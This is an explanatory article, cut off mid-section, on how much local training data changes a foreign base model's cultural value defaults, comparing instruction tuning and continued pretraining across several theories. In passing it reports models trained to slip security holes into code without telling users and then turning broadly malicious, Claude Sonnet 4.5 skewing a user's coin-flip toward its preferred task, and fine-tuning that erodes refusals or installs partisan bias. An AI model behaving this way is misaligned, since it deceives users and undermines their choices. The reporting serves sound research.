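# How Much Local Data It Takes to Change the Value Defaults of a Foreign Base Model

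## Value defaults and the two ways of adding local data

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training a strong model from scratch takes more computing power and text than most countries can muster. Many universities, ministries and companies therefore start with a model that a foreign developer has trained and released, then add local data, usually to improve how it handles the local language. But the model also answers questions on which societies disagree, such as whether abortion can be justified or what a grown child owes an ageing parent, and its answers initially reflect its foreign training. How much local data it takes to change those answers, and whether the change lasts, are practical questions without settled answers.

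There are two ways to add local data to a model. The cheap way is to collect a few thousand questions with good answers and train the model to answer like that. The expensive way is to continue the model's original training on billions of words of raw local text.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

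Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published every stage of its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion in midtraining (more next-word prediction, on selected material), then 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, to teach it to handle long documents. These three stages produce the base model, which then goes through instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The midtraining data deliberately includes some instructions and worked reasoning, so a modern base model has usually already seen a good deal of assistant-like text.

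Instruction tuning is supervised training on pairs of prompts and answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) write its objective as minimising −log π(y|x), averaged over the dataset, where π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. This training makes the example answers more probable. If those answers take a side, the model becomes more likely to take that side, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

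Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Two of the three common algorithms that Bhatia and colleagues describe also keep the model close to its state after instruction tuning. If both answers take the same stance and differ only in style, the pair carries no information about values.

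Continued pretraining goes back to plain next-word prediction on new text, with no answers marked as right. A newspaper archive may hold editorials for and against the same law, and training on it makes the model better at continuing both. So a billion words of local text may not push the default in any one direction, even if they teach the model a lot about the local argument.

In practice, national builders combine the two routes. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) adapted two foreign base models to Estonian, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the more multilingual Apertus 8B. Their main continued-pretraining mixture held 35.7 billion tokens, of which 8.6 billion were Estonian. The rest was English, code, mathematics and instruction-style text, included mainly to preserve the model's existing abilities. They then trained the models on 766,000 instruction pairs, about 626,000 of them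 purely English, followed by an English preference dataset, because no Estonian one existed. For their best model, they also subtracted the parameters of Meta's base model from those of its chat model and added half the difference.

The raw text was partly Estonian, while most of the examples of how an assistant should answer came from elsewhere. This is a sensible way to build language skill, and the Estonian scores did rise. But it makes the effect on values hard to trace, because a shift in such a model's values, or the lack of one, could come from any of four steps. Dorkin and colleagues did not test cultural knowledge because there was no established benchmark.

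### What counts as a value default

A value default is the stance a model takes on a value-laden question when the prompt names no country, culture or persona. Bhatia and colleagues distinguish value-laden questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, from questions that call for no normative judgement, such as what the current immigration rate is.

A model's value defaults are distinct from its fluency and cultural knowledge, which local data improves more visibly. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) treats skill in a language and closeness to its speakers' values as separate quantities. Similarly, a model can describe Vietnamese wedding customs correctly and still give advice about whom to marry that reflects Californian values.

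The values a model shows on request are the most misleading of these. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) compared the default answers of three small open models with their answers after a prompt that assigned a nationality and after one that gave a detailed profile drawn from that country's survey results. Under direct questioning, the models clustered in the Western part of the cultural map. In tests built on concrete scenarios, the detailed profile brought answers closer to the target country than the nationality alone did, most clearly for Vietnam and India, though no prompt produced a statistically significant gain for Llama. At least some of the models evidently already had information about those countries but needed a prompt to bring it out. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, also reports from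 other work that models tilt persistently towards Western liberal norms but show different values when a prompt supplies a profile.

### How to count a dose

An instruction set of 5,000 examples at 300 tokens each contains 1.5 million tokens. A continued-pretraining run of 50 billion tokens is about 33,000 times larger. Both are small compared with a pretraining run of 15 trillion tokens. The continued-pretraining run is a third of one per cent of that size, and the instruction set is one ten-millionth. The 15 trillion figure is realistic, since *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) puts the main pretraining run of Llama 3 at 15.6 trillion tokens.

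Each parameter update in the EstLLM continued pretraining used about 4.2 million tokens, and the run on Llama made 11,425 updates. The whole 5,000-example set would supply roughly a third of the tokens for one update. Continued pretraining of the Llama version took 10,592 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), compared with 240 for instruction tuning and 26 for preference optimisation.

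The gap describes what national builders typically add, but a developer's full post-training can be as large as a national continued-pretraining run. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in the post-training of the Olmo 3 family and 37.5 billion unique tokens in that of SmolLM3, another open model.

Token counts also leave out important differences between the two methods. Standard instruction tuning trains the model only on the answers, so prompt tokens do not count towards the objective. Five thousand answers that all concern family duty are far more concentrated than raw text, which may mention the subject only once in many pages. The learning rate, which scales each update, differs too. Dorkin and colleagues used 0.00005 for continued pretraining, 0.00002 for instruction tuning and 0.0000005 for preference optimisation.

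Researchers state a dose of local data in at least four ways. They can count examples, which suits instruction data, or tokens, which suits raw text. They can also give the mixing share, which is the fraction of the training mixture made up of new material, or the number of passes (epochs) over the same data. Three passes over 5,000 examples make 15,000 exposures to only 5,000 different texts.

The EstLLM runs show that the two ways of adding local data are not interchangeable. The Llama version trained on the Estonian corpus alone averaged 64.1 on Estonian benchmarks and 67.0 on English ones. When the same corpus was part of the larger mixture, the averages were 69.5 and 75.4. The mixed run scored higher on Estonian even though only about a quarter of its data was Estonian, but it was also longer, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the lower share from that of longer training.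 Second and third passes over the Estonian text raised the Estonian average only slightly, to 70.2 and then 70.4. These benchmarks measure language and reasoning, and values may respond quite differently to share and repetition.

### How researchers measure a default

Most studies borrow questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about family, religion, work and politics since 1981. Together with its European sister survey, it covers nationally representative samples of adults in 92 countries. Interviewers record each answer as a number, often from 1 to 10. Researchers put the same questions to a model and compute how far its answers are from a country's.

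In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) rescales every answer to run from 0 to 1 and averages the squared differences between the model's answers and the national means. For comparison, the distance between human populations is 0.009 for the United States and Britain and 0.069 for Germany and Iran.

The Inglehart-Welzel map boils the survey down to two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival to self-expression. Dang and colleagues list the ten items behind it:

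| Axis | Survey items |
|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | importance of God; obedience or independence in children; abortion; national pride; respect for authority |
| Survival to self-expression | security or self-expression as a priority; happiness; homosexuality; signing petitions; trust in other people |

Ten items are not many. The two axes also have a correlation of 0.47 across countries, so a model that moves along one will tend to move along the other.

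A third measure uses free-form answers instead of a questionnaire. Bhatia and colleagues asked a model 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. They averaged these three probabilities over each topic and took the result as the model's value on it. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent. This method is closer to how people use chatbots, but its results depend on GPT-4o's judgment of each answer's stance.

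### Why survey answers from models are shaky

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or asking for the full text of an option instead of its number. The answers often moved by more than the standard deviation between countries. If a study finds a national shift of ordinary size using one fixed questionnaire, that shift may therefore be no larger than one caused by a change in presentation.

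The way a model produces its answers matters as much. Libovický had one Mistral model reason before answering and compared its answers with those of American respondents. When the model always took its most probable next token, its distance from them was 0.188, far more than separates Germany from Iran. When the same model, with identical parameters, sampled its answers with some randomness, the distance fell to 0.022, which is normal between Western countries. The smaller distance somewhat overstates the similarity, because the model's answers to different questions were not related to one another the way people's answers are.

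Models also avoid taking a position. When Dang and colleagues questioned them directly, Llama refused 10 per cent of the questions under the simple nationality prompt and 30 per cent under the detailed one, while 40 per cent of Qwen's answers were 5 or 6 on the ten-point scale. A map position computed from such answers will look moderate whether or not the model's values are.

The most useful diagnosis comes from personality and risk questionnaires. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave such tests to 56 models and wrote each answer as

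x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias towards one end of the scale regardless of the question, and ε noise. The keying k is +1 for items where agreement indicates the trait ("I worry about things") and −1 for items where it indicates the opposite ("I keep my cool"). On the personality test, bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every item.

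Suppose that before local training a model averages 3 on a five-point scale, both on items where agreement indicates the trait and on items where agreement indicates its opposite. If it averages 4 on both after training, it has become more inclined to agree, but the trait has not changed. If it averages 4 on the first kind and 2 on the second, the trait has shifted by a full point. A questionnaire with only the first kind of item would give the same result in both cases. Instruction data full of obliging answers could easily raise agreement on both kinds of item.

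The first remedy is to include reversed items, and the second is to ask every question with the options in both orders and average the results. Libovický also samples dozens of answers per question and uses more than one measure of distance. Dang and colleagues replace abstract questions with forced choices in concrete situations, such as whether to support a company's plan to swap religious holidays for elective ones. They measure the probabilities of options A and B, which avoids refusals. But first-token probabilities can fail to match what a chat model goes on to write, so Dorkin and colleagues scored their chat models on written answers.

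Measuring a default with scenarios does not give one fixed number either. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 224 scenarios to twenty models. The share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.80 when the models judged someone else's behaviour and 0.57 when they acted for a user. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, mainly at the extremes, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The test has no human baseline, and its options were in a fixed order. Where a word-based check could identify the secular or emancipative option, that option was nearly always second. Comparisons between models on one instrument are safer than any model's position on the map. The effect of a given amount of local data is best judged by comparing a model before and after training on it, ideally alongside a copy trained on the same amount of unrelated data.

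### Selecting a persona and rewriting values

Even a well-measured shift in value defaults could mean either that training selected a different character or that it rewrote the model's values. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe pretraining as learning to simulate many characters, and later training as drawing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. Suppose a builder trains an American base model on 5,000 answers about family duty from a Vietnamese point of view, and the model then advises people, unprompted, to take in their ageing parents. Under persona selection, pretraining had already supplied a character who talks like that, and the new data made it the default. The American-sounding character would still be there, and a little further training might bring it back. A rewriting of values would hold on questions outside the 5,000 examples, survive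 later training on unrelated material such as programming exercises, and leave the old default no easier to restore than any other. Holding on new questions is weak evidence by itself, because a selected character would have opinions on those too, so the other two conditions matter more.

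## What theory predicts about dose

Two lines of theory are relevant to how much data it takes to select a persona or rewrite values. One runs from the superficial alignment hypothesis to the persona selection model, and the other is the theory of elasticity. Researchers have rarely developed either for national values.

### How little data instruction tuning needs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should turn a base model into a decent assistant. To test it, they trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Human judges found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's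 in 43 per cent of cases, and tended to prefer them to answers from the same base model trained on 52,000 examples.

In smaller tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, while more examples of the same kind brought sharply diminishing returns. Two thousand answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on many subjects, worked better than 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a how-to question. By this reasoning, 5,000 answers that all concern family duty would be a smaller effective dose than 5,000 on varied subjects.

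*LIMA* comes closest to addressing values in its handling of harmful requests. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples showed the model refusing such a request, fully or in part, and explaining why. The trained model then responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. This result doesn't give a dose for refusal, because many of the other 987 examples also set a helpful and civil tone and may have contributed to the safe responses.

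The claim that a few examples are enough holds up less well for skills. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step question answering and instruction following. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. A curve like this has no plateau. If b were 5, every doubling of the data would raise performance by about 15 per cent, whether from 100 to 200 examples or from 5,000 to 10,000. The fit was less regular for instruction following than for the reasoning tasks.

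Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting improvements levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. A model trained on the *LIMA* examples solved 14.7 per cent of school mathematics problems in one set, compared with 46.5 per cent for a model trained on 1,000 mathematics examples. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the *LIMA* model's answers 84.4 per cent of the time. This is a concern for anyone who uses a judge model to score values, because a few hundred examples can change the manner of an answer enough to sway the judge.

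*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the vague word "superficial" with a length. Take a task T, a target score δ and a model with parameters θ. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The program might contain training examples compressed by the model, a prompt, or a small set of extra parameters. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

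On the same kind of school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. None of the pretrained models in the study had scored above 30 per cent unaided. Reaching 78.4 per cent took about 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much. Early gains take far less information than later ones, so the *LIMA* result and the power law can both be true. These lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can compute the length of the shortest possible program.

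The base version of SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes before its mathematics score levelled off. After the developer's own post-training, increasing the program beyond about a kilobyte made little difference to the score, although the post-training data had included training examples for the same task.

### Why mathematics scores do not settle the case of values

A base model that gets a sum wrong often can't do much better without learning something new, but one that advises a user to put a career before ageing parents could usually have written the opposite advice, since its pretraining text contains both. Choosing between two stances the model can already express takes one bit of information in principle. Picking one of the 92 countries in the values surveys takes about 6.5 bits, and recording ten survey answers on ten-point scales takes about 33. These numbers are tiny next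 to 4,358, though they leave out what it takes to get the model to act on the information, and gradient training delivers it inefficiently. Still, they suggest that values the model already knows about should behave like format, which levels off after about 100 examples, rather than like arithmetic.

The comparison fails if the base model's knowledge of the country is poor. The model then lacks the local stance partly because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and the power law may predict the dose better. Dang and colleagues' results with nationality prompts are consistent with a mix of the two cases, because the prompts moved some models closer to some countries but left a considerable gap.

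Training can also move a model's values past the target. One-sided examples on religion or divorce would first bring the model closer to a country's survey average and then push it further away on the other side. A power law fitted to mathematics accuracy does not capture this reversal, because the best possible score is 100 per cent and a model cannot overshoot it.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) offers a more direct hint. It isolates the part of alignment that retraining only the model's output layer can reproduce. This part was enough for safety and for removing toxic language, but it fell short on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Refusing a harmful request is closer to a value than solving an equation is, so the result suggests that a small dose may be enough. However, *Operationalising the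 Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* disputes the method, arguing that there is no good reason to confine "superficial" to the output layer, and shows that other ways of adapting the model score higher with shorter programs.

### From format to character

The persona selection model applies a similar idea to personality. According to Marks and colleagues, training on a prompt and its answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way, including on matters the example doesn't touch.

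Their best evidence comes from odd fine-tuning results. Models trained to insert security holes into code without telling the user sometimes express a wish to harm people. This broader misbehaviour disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, although the code is the same. Insecure code written on request is evidence of obedience, not of the carelessness or malice that inserting it unasked would show. Models trained to use archaic bird names may also state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

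If every prompt in a Vietnamese dataset includes an instruction to answer as a Vietnamese adviser would, the answers show only that the Assistant can follow that instruction, and training on them should do little to change its default. Training on the same answers should change the default much more if the prompts name no country. This prediction follows from Marks and colleagues' account, but they don't test it.

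The account also draws on experiments with raw text. In one, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, adding descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better or worse, accordingly. Next-word training can evidently shape the assistant's default values if the text describes AI assistants. Ordinary national newspapers mostly describe people, so they should mainly give the model more and better local characters to draw on.

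Studies of models' internals support the idea that later training reuses parts formed earlier. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that makes a trait stronger or weaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that vectors from early in pretraining still steered the same traits in the fully post-trained model. Post-training mainly changed how strongly the traits showed, and most of the suppression happened during preference optimisation. This is evidence that general traits survive, but not that a given base model contains a convincing Estonian or Vietnamese character.

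One objection is that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so if models trained on it had stayed benign, a defender could have called that a success too. A fair reply is that if malicious programmers are more likely than others to write such code, training on it should make malice more probable than before, even if it remains rare. Still, most of the evidence came before the theory was formally stated, and predictions made in advance would be more convincing.

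Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates the odds on characters the model already has. Some internal features appear only after post-training, though in one study they made up less than 1 per cent of the total. Small models trained on hard chess puzzles also seem to have acquired abilities that their base versions lacked. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model continued the user's words with the result that led to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time, and with the other result only 1 per cent of the time. Its base version was close to even across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing, which is hard to explain if post-training only changes which character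 is speaking. Marks and colleagues also expect the view that post-training merely elicits what the base model already has to weaken as developers scale post-training up.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

An invented example shows what strict selection implies about dose. Let L be a local character and F the foreign default, and suppose that before any local training the odds of L against F are 1 to 1,000. Each training answer is 1.1 times as likely to come from L as from F. This number is the likelihood ratio, r. If the examples are independent, Bayes' rule gives, after n of them,

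odds of L = (1/1,000) × 1.1^n

Even odds require 1.1^n = 1,000, so n = ln 1,000 / ln 1.1, or about 73 examples. Odds of 99 to 1 require 1.1^n = 99,000, or about 121 examples.

| Likelihood ratio per example | Examples to reach even odds | Examples to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 73 | 121 |
| 1.01 | 695 | 1,157 |
| 1.001 | 6,912 | 11,509 |

Across the table, the number of examples needed varies a hundredfold depending on how distinctive each one is. The starting odds matter much less. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and a ratio of 1.1, reaching even odds would take 145 examples instead of 73. But if the model learned no such character in pretraining, the starting odds are zero, and no number of examples would select it. Training would still change the model's answers, but it would have to build something new, and this calculation doesn't estimate how much data that would take.

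The curve's shape is also misleading. If each example multiplies the odds of L by 1.1, the probability of L is about 1 per cent after 25 examples, 10 per cent after 50 and 93 per cent after 100. Someone who tested only at 25 and 100 examples would probably report a threshold, even though every example had the same effect on the odds. Real discontinuities may exist, such as the phase transitions that some data-mixing experiments find, but a steep rise alone can't establish that a model's values have been rewritten.

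Under this arithmetic, raw text has little effect on the default unless it favours one side. An editorial that favours L multiplies the odds by 1.1, and an equally clear one against L divides them by 1.1. An archive of 1,000 such editorials, 520 for and 480 against, therefore has the effect of 40 one-sided examples, which raises the probability of L to just over 4 per cent. A small instruction set can move the default more than a much larger archive. The archive may contribute earlier, by raising the starting odds from zero.

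After 121 examples for L, another 121 that favour F just as strongly would restore the original odds. Unrelated material that fits both characters equally well would change nothing, though programming examples written in the style of an American assistant may not be neutral. Gradient training is also not exactly Bayesian. Near-copies of one answer aren't independent evidence, learning rates change the weight of each example, and heavy training may damage the model's ability to keep characters apart, a failure called persona-model collapse. The figures of 73 and 121 illustrate the process but are not useful as estimates for a real model.

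### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect the size of the original training to matter a great deal. They define elasticity as a model's tendency to keep, or return to, the distribution it learned in pretraining. It combines resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is hard to move away from that distribution, and rebound, meaning that the further alignment has moved the model, the faster it returns when trained in the opposite direction.

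The theory uses the link between prediction and compression. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. Ji and colleagues consider a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, a smaller one D₂, such as the alignment data, and a still smaller disturbance D₃. Write γ₁ and γ₂ for the model's normalised compression rates on the first two datasets. The theorem is

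dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

Here k = |D₁|/|D₂|, the ratio of the dataset sizes, is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, the relative size of the disturbance, is very small. Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In words, when new data disturb the model, its compression of the small dataset changes about k times as fast as its compression of the large one.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer spring stretches less, so stiffness times extension is the same for both. Stiffness represents dataset size, and extension represents the change in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the dataset's.

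For a national model built on 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, the ratio depends heavily on the route:

- 5,000 instruction examples, or 1.5 million tokens: k = 15 trillion / 1.5 million = 10 million
- continued pretraining on 50 billion tokens: k = 15 trillion / 50 billion = 300

Taken at face value, the spring analogy implies that the effect of the instruction set is 10 million times softer than that of pretraining, while the effect of the continued-pretraining corpus is only 300 times softer. Both effects would give way before that of pretraining, but the effect of the continued-pretraining corpus would be far harder to displace.

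### What the elasticity experiments found

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues trained Llama base models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a version after each part. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier ones' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. The gaps ranged from large (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the lower loss may only mean that earlier versions write more predictable text, which any model would learn more easily.

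The rebound experiments bear more directly on dose. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions. They then trained each model on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started higher, but fell faster and ended lower than models with less. Their decline was steepest over the first few examples and slower after that.

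Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial drop was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that were pretrained on more text, up to 3 trillion tokens. The effect remained when preference optimisation replaced ordinary fine-tuning in the second stage, and when negative reviews came before positive ones in training. This is decent evidence that an early change can vanish quickly, but the second dataset always taught the opposite of the first. A national builder has more reason to fear a later round of unrelated data, such as programming examples, which these experiments didn't include.

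### Does the theorem apply to a national model?

The theorem assumes the model compresses all the datasets together, with every token weighted equally. Real training is sequential, usually with little or no old text mixed into the local data, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate influence. Just 1,000 examples were enough to turn LLaMA into an assistant, which could hardly have happened if token counts alone decided behaviour. A mixed run such as EstLLM's is somewhat closer to the theorem's setting, but its mixture still isn't the original pretraining corpus.

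The condition on l also limits where the theorem applies, because the disturbance has to be much smaller than the local dataset. If a builder follows 1.5 million tokens of local answers with 15 million tokens of general instructions, l is 10 and the theorem doesn't apply. After 50 billion tokens of local text, the same instructions give l = 0.0003, which is well within range. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a common version of the case where its prediction seems most dramatic.

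The theorem also has a problem with the direction of change. Before the disturbance arrives, the model in the proof is the best joint fit to the first two datasets. Near a best fit, a tiny change leaves the total loss, weighted by dataset size, the same to a first approximation. If the fit to one dataset gets worse, the fit to the other must therefore get better, in inverse proportion to the sizes. This gives the factor k but with opposite signs, whereas the theorem has both rates moving the same way. The proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps. The argument still supports the claim that the fit to the small dataset moves about k times as much as the fit to the other, but only experiments can settle whether it gets worse.

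Compression rates don't measure values directly. A model could drift back towards its pretraining in vocabulary and sentence length while still advising people to take in their parents, and the rates would reflect the drift but not the advice. The pretraining distribution also differs from a foreign assistant's default. It includes many nationalities and opinions, so a model that returned to it might become less consistent without becoming more American.

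A rival account drops the special role of pretraining. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, split the effect of each training step into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current state. In their simplest case the rebound force is

−π⁺ Σ(p⁺ᵢ)² + π⁻ Σ(p⁻ⱼ)²

where π⁺ is the probability that the model gives the desired kind of answer, π⁻ is the probability that it doesn't, and the p's are the probabilities of the possible next tokens within each kind. The sums of squares measure narrowness. Suppose a model gives the local view 90 per cent of the time. If those answers can open in ten equally likely ways, the sum is 0.1 and the first term is −0.09. If they can open in only two, the sum is 0.5 and the term is −0.45, five times as strong.

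On this account, 5,000 answers that all sound alike would produce a more fragile default than 5,000 varied ones. The rebound also works in both directions, so a strongly foreign default is unstable for the same reason as a strongly local one. This account could also better explain why the most heavily trained models in the earlier experiments ended below the others. A pull towards a common resting point can explain why those models fell fastest, but not why they overshot. The overshoot would make more sense if heavier training had also made their answers less varied.

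Huang and colleagues found that models whose alignment had faded relearned it faster than they had first learned it, in tests on safety, sentiment and the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code induces. The earlier training still had an effect even where it no longer showed in the models' answers. A local default that disappears from a national model after an update might therefore take little training to restore. The derivation assumes that examples influence one another in a fairly stable way during training, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs than for 50 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

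The content of later data matters as well as the amount. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained Qwen and Llama chat models on different selections of 3,000 harmless instruction examples from the same set. They selected examples by the size of their gradients, which measure how much each example calls for the model to change. Qwen complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful test requests before training, 5.8 per cent after training on examples with mid-sized gradients, and 18.4 per cent after training on those with the largest.

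The high-gradient selection also left both models closer to their pretrained distributions. For Llama, the divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51, against 0.68 for the middle selection. Many of the high-gradient examples had very short answers, whereas the models usually wrote long ones. Bach and colleagues interpret the lower divergence as support for elasticity, although the correlations between the examples' gradients and the direction back to the pretrained parameters were modest, at 0.18 to 0.41 where they appeared at all. At the least, two later datasets of the same size can do very different amounts of damage.

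### Predictions for small and large doses

None of these theories gives a number of examples or tokens that a builder could rely on. They disagree about what should happen during training on local data, and especially about what should happen afterwards.

| Account | A few thousand local answers | Tens of billions of tokens of mostly local text | Later training on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
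| Superficial alignment hypothesis | Enough to change the default if the base model already knows the local stance; more of the same adds little | Improves knowledge of local views; instruction data still set the manner of answering | No definite prediction |
| Persona selection | A steep but smooth switch, earlier if the answers are distinctive; no switch if the character is missing | Supplies local characters; moves the default mainly if the text leans one way or describes AI assistants | Neutral data leave the switch in place; contrary answers undo it cheaply |
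| Elasticity | A visible change that is easy to displace (k of about 10 million for 1.5 million tokens) | A change much harder to displace (k of about 300 for 50 billion tokens) | A return towards the pretraining distribution, fast at first |
| Rebound from narrowness (Huang and colleagues) | Fragile if the answers are alike, sturdier if they vary | Sturdier if the text keeps the model's answers varied; size alone does not decide | Reversal is possible in either direction, and relearning is faster than learning |

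## Experiments that fine-tune on opinions and ordinary instructions

A few hundred partisan answers are enough to move a model's stances on American political questions, and ordinary chat data with no political purpose also moves them. Nearly all the training data is in English, and most of the questions and opinions are American, so the experiments show that stances move easily, but they don't show that a model has acquired a foreign culture. Fine-tuning on national survey answers comes closer to testing that.

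### A thousand partisan answers

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write roughly 6,000 prompts on six topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. For each prompt, GPT-4 wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both under 100 words and without party labels. They then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers on a single topic, all leaning the same way.

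GPT-4 labelled each answer from the trained models as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1). A model's score was the average of these labels, so it could shift by at most 2 points. Before training, GPT-3.5 and Llama both leaned left on most topics. Training on right-leaning answers shifted them the most, in some cases by nearly 2 points, and on some topics the new right-wing bias was stronger than the original left-wing one. GPT-3.5 shifted more than Llama.

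The shift also spread to topics outside the training data. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science, even though Chen and colleagues had removed any training prompt that touched on another of the six topics. The models also moved in the expected directions on the political compass test, which has 62 questions written by people and its own scoring rule. This suggests that they had learned more than phrases that GPT-4 labels as partisan. That was a concern because GPT-4 had both written the training answers and judged the results.

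The researchers trained Llama on 100, 500 or 1,000 answers about gender and sexuality and tested it on three other topics. A hundred left-leaning answers brought its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and 500 moved them little further. A hundred right-leaning answers moved the same two topics clearly to the right, and larger sets produced smaller additional shifts. On immigration, where Llama had started out roughly neutral, a hundred left-leaning answers took the score to about −0.7, while a hundred right-leaning ones hardly changed it, and larger sets moved it only slowly. So even for one model and one dataset, the number of examples needed depends on the topic and the direction.

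Persona selection would explain the spread. Conservative views on race, guns and science appear together in American text, so a model can infer a lot about the speaker from answers on one topic. The same text contains far less about which opinions go together in Estonia or Vietnam, so there is less reason to expect that training on a hundred answers about family duty would also teach the model the rest of a Vietnamese outlook.

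The template for collecting answers asked the models for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology", which could be left, right or neutral. This wording doesn't favour either side, but it probably makes the models seem more partisan than they would be in ordinary use, both before and after training, so the size of the shifts should be treated with some caution.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3 to express five American political positions, from Progressive-Left to Conservative-Right, using politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills before Congress. Fine-tuning made the models much better at telling neighbouring positions apart. Naming the position in the prompt then brought only a little further improvement, as one would expect if training had already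 made that position the default.

### Ordinary instruction data

Most builders train on general instruction sets rather than partisan essays, and Bhatia and colleagues measured how two popular sets affect a model's values. The English part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, supplied 255,751 training examples. Alpaca supplied 46,801 synthetic tasks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The four base models were Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion.

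The researchers saved each model at intervals during training and put their 550 value-laden questions to every saved version. The questions began as prompts written by people in 75 countries, so they are less American than the partisan sets. For each of the 11 topics, the researchers computed two quantities:

drift magnitude = v_end(T, s) − v_start(T, s)

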